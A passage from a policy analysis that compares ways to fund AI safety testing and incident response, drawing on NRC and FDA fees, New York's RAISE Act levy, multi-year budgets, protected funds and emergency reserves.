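Fee income follows the size of the industry, sometimes with a long delay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired staff in the late 2000s for a wave of new reactors that never came, and GAO found that its budget and fees had declined little since 2010. According to a think tank figure reported in World Nuclear News' *NRC fees must change to enable innovation, says panel*, the money later fell by more than 30% from its mid-2010s level, as plants closed and applications dwindled. The think tank also complains that applicants have to pay before they earn any revenue, which makes it harder for new firms to enter the market.

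A similar two-part fee would suit AI testing. In the earlier invented example, a testing centre had fixed costs of $3 million a year and spent $700,000 on each model. It could charge developers $700,000 per model and divide the fixed costs among them. If they released twenty models instead of ten, its income would rise from $10 million to $17 million without a new budget decision. But if Congress kept the centre's spending limit at $10 million, as it could under the nuclear arrangement, the centre couldn't spend the extra $7 million.

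### Drug-review fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992. An application that includes clinical data costs about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. The companies agreed to pay because the FDA promised faster reviews. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and it has done so every time.

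Congress lets the FDA collect the fees only if its ordinary budget stays above a floor that rises with inflation. A legislature that gives an agency fee income will be tempted to cut its public funding by the same amount, but here the agency could then lose its fees as well. Drug companies want quick reviews, so they have a reason to defend the public funding too. The safeguard doesn't cover everything, and in 2025 the health department still planned to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs.

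Critics say the fees make the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. The agency negotiates its review targets with the industry before each renewal, and the early agreements reflected what the industry was willing to pay for. For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, when rare side effects come to light. Congress relaxed that restriction in 2002 and removed it in 2007.

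The effect on safety is disputed. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff challenged their data. Even if Carpenter was right, the deadlines caused the harm, and a legislature could impose fees without deadlines. Faster reviews also get useful drugs to patients sooner, so a few more withdrawals wouldn't prove the bargain was bad.

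An AI testing centre could easily face the same pressure. Developers would gladly pay for a quick test that let them release a model on schedule, but would be less interested in paying the centre to monitor that model for the next two years. It would be safer for legislators to set the fee by formula and let the centre decide how to spend the money.

### New York's charge on AI developers

New York has enacted a levy of this kind in its RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers of the most powerful models.

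The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers pay the full cost of administering the law, in "pro rata shares". A large developer is one that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and has revenue above $500 million a year. It may not operate such a model in New York without paying its share. If it pays late, the office administering the law can fine it an amount equal to what it owes.

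The act doesn't set an amount or specify whether each developer's share depends on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, about what Anthropic took in every half hour in the first half of 2026. The charge is therefore very unlikely to hurt any developer. Because the developers owe whatever the office costs, its income can grow with its workload if the department is willing to send larger bills.

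However, the levy pays for an office that mostly reads documents. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and regularly submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office reviews the incident reports and, from 2028, will publish an annual report. The act does not require the office to test models or send people to contain an incident. The office may write further rules, though mainly about what developers must report or publish.

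Congress could also override the act. Roll Call reports that Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363, is leading a separate draft that would give the US centre legal status and pre-empt many state AI laws. Transformer says that draft has almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. If a later version passed, New York could lose both its levy and the duties the levy funds.

A national levy could raise far more. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would have raised about $16 million from Anthropic alone in the first half of 2026, more than the US centre gets from Congress in a year. Revenue is a rough guide to danger, since a small firm can build a dangerous model, but it is easy to audit and would grow with the industry.

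### Budgets fixed for several years

The UK institute has a planned budget of £60 million a year until 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. A fixed plan lets it sign longer contracts and offer people jobs that will still exist in three years, which the US centre can't easily do while it runs on stopgap funding. But a sum fixed in cash shrinks whenever the work gets more expensive. If the cost of the same testing rises by a share *g* each year, the last year's budget will buy

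$$\frac{\pounds60\text{ million}}{(1+g)^4}$$

at 2025/26 prices.

| Yearly rise in the cost of the same work | What £60 million buys in 2029/30, at 2025/26 prices | Share of the 2025/26 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £55.4 million | 84% |
| 5% | £49.4 million | 75% |
| 10% | £41.0 million | 62% |
| 20% | £28.9 million | 44% |

The first row shows ordinary inflation. The others are guesses about how costs would change if salaries for AI specialists keep climbing or each model takes longer to test. Costs could also fall, because AI models can now do some of the testing. But harder tests and more models have probably pushed costs up so far.

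The obvious solution is to set funding by a formula, such as an amount per major model released, instead of a flat sum. Finance ministries dislike such formulas because they can't predict the cost. A compromise would be to keep the flat sum but agree in advance to review it if the number of new models passes a threshold.

### Permanent legal status

H.R. 9363 would establish the US centre in law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this would let the centre do roughly what it does now, but a little better. According to the article, the stability might also help the centre attract staff, and an administration would find it harder to abolish. Both benefits seem real, given how often the centre changed leaders in 2026. But the bill would only authorise the money, not appropriate it, and the Chemical Safety Board took eight years to open even though it was also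 established by law.

The BRIC disaster grants had much stronger legal protection, but they still stopped for almost a year and restarted only because states sued. The states could sue because they had lost grants. It isn't clear who could sue over the US centre, since it doesn't pay grants, and a citizen who feared an untested model would struggle to persuade a judge that closing the centre had injured them personally. A law could get around this by requiring the centre to test every model above a certain size, since missed tests would at least be easy to count, but Congress would still have to pay for the tests.

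### Funds outside the yearly budget

Congress can also provide money permanently, so that an agency doesn't have to ask for it every year. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 did this with the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which pays for vaccination, disease surveillance and similar work. Under the law, the fund was to receive $15 billion over its first ten years and $2 billion a year after that.

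Politicians soon began drawing on the fund to pay for other things. In 2012 Congress took $6.25 billion from its future payments, mainly to help avoid a cut in doctors' fees under Medicare, the health programme for older people. The next year the Obama administration, which had championed the fund, used about $450 million of it to help people sign up for health insurance. Congress took another $3.5 billion in 2016 to help pay for a law on medical research and drug approval.

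Legislators may even target money promised for future years. Under US budget rules, they often have to offset new spending with savings elsewhere, and a large sum that nobody has spent yet is easy to cut. The fund has still paid out billions of dollars, but some of that went to programmes that the ordinary health budget used to cover.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, seemed safer until Congress cut its funding cap in July 2025. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Congress originally capped the amount at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. The 2025 cut lowered the cap to 6.5%, which reduced the maximum the bureau could request for that year from about $823 million to about $446 million.

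The bureau's funding had already proved vulnerable in another way, because the Fed pays what the bureau's director requests. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, requested nothing for the next quarter, arguing that the bureau already had enough in reserve. An agency with its own source of money can still lose it if a hostile Congress changes the law or if its director doesn't want the money.

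These funds still have some value, because Congress must pass a law to take the money away, whereas an ordinary programme loses its money if Congress does nothing. That difference matters in a divided legislature. But in 2025 the bureau's opponents had majorities in both chambers, and a budget procedure let them change the cap without any votes from the other party. Whether an agency should escape yearly scrutiny at all is also debatable, since the same protection would preserve a wasteful programme.

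### Reserves released by an emergency

A reserve fund holds money that officials may spend only after a defined event. In 1983, Congress created one that the health secretary can use after declaring a public health emergency. The fund still existed in law when the Zika virus arrived in 2016, but it held only about $57,000 because Congress had stopped putting money in.

In 2018 Congress set up a second reserve, at the CDC, with an initial $50 million, and this one worked. The health department drew $105 million from it early in 2020, about a month before Congress passed its first emergency spending law for Covid-19. The health secretary can use the reserve before a formal emergency is declared if there is a significant risk that one is coming. The $105 million was tiny compared with the funding that followed, but early money can pay for measures such as laboratory tests and airport screening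 while Congress is still drafting a spending bill.

Somebody still has to decide that the emergency has begun. An official may hesitate because a false alarm can end a career, as in Fishman and Klunover's model. A fixed formula avoids this problem but can pay late or not at all. The World Bank launched a pandemic facility in 2017 that was partly insurance, with private investors bearing the losses. For Ebola, the insurance paid only if the disease killed at least 20 people in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but almost all of them were in one country, so the insurance paid nothing. For Covid-19 it paid about $196 million, but the outbreak did not meet the conditions for payment until the end of March 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency.

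The nearest thing the United States has to a reserve for AI incidents is the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. In 2021, Congress gave it $100 million over five years. CISA can use the fund to help victims once the homeland security secretary declares a "significant incident", and an attack by an AI agent on a hospital network could presumably qualify. But a declaration would do little good if CISA had too few trained people to send, so a reserve is much better suited to paying for recovery and outside contractors than for detection.

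An AI reserve would also need someone other than the developer to declare the emergency. Under the RAISE Act, the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. If that judgement also released money that the developer later had to repay, the developer would have a reason to decide that the event did not qualify.

### Making the benefit visible

The other approach is to give legislators and voters better evidence of what a capacity does, for example by giving it an everyday use. The UK's Met Office issues storm warnings, but people also check its forecasts every morning. Under DSIT's published plans, the Met Office's budget rises 12%, from £310 million in 2025/26 to £347 million in 2029/30, while the AI institute's falls by 9%. The Met Office also gets extra money in 2027/28 because a payment is due on a supercomputer contract the department has signed.

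Two budget lines are weak evidence, and weather forecasting is much older than AI testing, but other cases also suggest that everyday usefulness protects funding. The catalogue of software flaws got its contract back within hours, after the people who use it daily complained. The US centre won its $10 million loan by promising to save other agencies money when they buy AI systems. The danger is that a centre with a secure budget may spend most of its time helping agencies choose office software and do very little testing for dangerous abilities.

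Exercises can reveal gaps in preparedness before a disaster does. In March 1998, federal officials rehearsed an attack with a genetically engineered virus and found that they couldn't cope. Within months, President Clinton asked Congress for money to stockpile medicines, and the first $51 million for what became the Strategic National Stockpile followed. The exercise wasn't the only reason, because Clinton was already worried about germ weapons, partly from reading a novel about them. Crimson Contagion, a 2019 flu exercise, exposed a shortage of masks but didn't lead to an order for more before the COVID-19 pandemic.

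Near misses may work better than exercises because nobody can dismiss them as hypothetical. The attack on Hugging Face gave Obernolte a concrete reason to ask for a bigger testing budget. So far the attack has led to statements but no appropriation, though Congress hasn't finished its first budget since then. Reports of near misses could also backfire if the public concluded that the testers had failed, so it would help to publish what changed because of each one.

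Publishing a figure seems most effective when the law requires action based on it. The FDIC publishes its reserve ratio every quarter and must adopt a plan to restore the ratio if it falls below the legal minimum. It had to do so in 2008 and 2020, and it raised its charges on banks both times. This is better evidence than any of the other examples because the same rule produced the same response twice. However, the response depended on the FDIC's power to charge banks, and a testing centre would need a similar source of money.

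An AI testing centre could publish the share of major new models it tested before release and how many of its findings led to a repair. A law could then require the government to explain the shortfall to Congress, or to raise the levy, if the share tested fell below, say, 80%. The centre might respond by testing every model superficially, so outsiders would also have to check the quality of the tests, perhaps by planting flaws to see whether the centre found them.

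### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Protection from cuts | Growth with need | Independence from industry | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy that the regulator sets and keeps | Good, unless the regulator cuts its own rates | Good if the law sets no ceiling | At risk, since payers lobby over rates | Weak, with no yearly vote |
| Fees with spending set by Congress | Moderate | Good only if Congress raises the limit | At risk, especially if payers negotiate the terms | Good |
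| Multi-year settlement | Good until the next review | None if the sum is fixed | Good | Good, at each review |
| Permanent legal status | Protects the body more than its money | None | Good | Good |
| Permanent fund outside the budget | Good until a majority wants savings | Only if a formula provides it | Good | Weak |
| Reserve with a trigger | Poor, since it can sit empty | Quick in an emergency, if it has money | Good | Depends on who declares the emergency |

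A levy fits AI safety evaluation best, because the industry is rich and growing and its companies determine how much testing there is to do. The main risk is that evaluators become less independent of the companies that fund them. Legislators can reduce that risk by setting the rate themselves, keeping those companies out of decisions about tests, and requiring a minimum level of public funding, like the one that protects the FDA. AI incident response needs both steady funding for the people on call and a reserve for the contractors and equipment that an emergency requires.

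The arrangements also address different causes of neglect. Published results and everyday uses counter the visibility effect. Ring-fencing and outside audits help where voters suspect that officials are spending money on their friends. A trigger based on a formula spares an official the risk of calling a false alarm, although a formula that is too strict can hold back money when it is needed, as the World Bank's facility shows. Multi-year settlements take the decision out of the yearly budget round. A levy best addresses the expectation of rescue, because it makes the companies that may need rescuing, or may harm others, pay in advance. Deposit insurance also charges riskier banks more.

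None of these arrangements corrects legislators' mistaken belief that voters prefer relief. Polling might correct it, and in some places would have to come first, since a legislature won't vote for a protected budget it doesn't want. Congress strengthened the FDIC's fund in 2010, while hundreds of banks were failing. The restriction that let most banks pay nothing dates from 1996, when failures had become rare.
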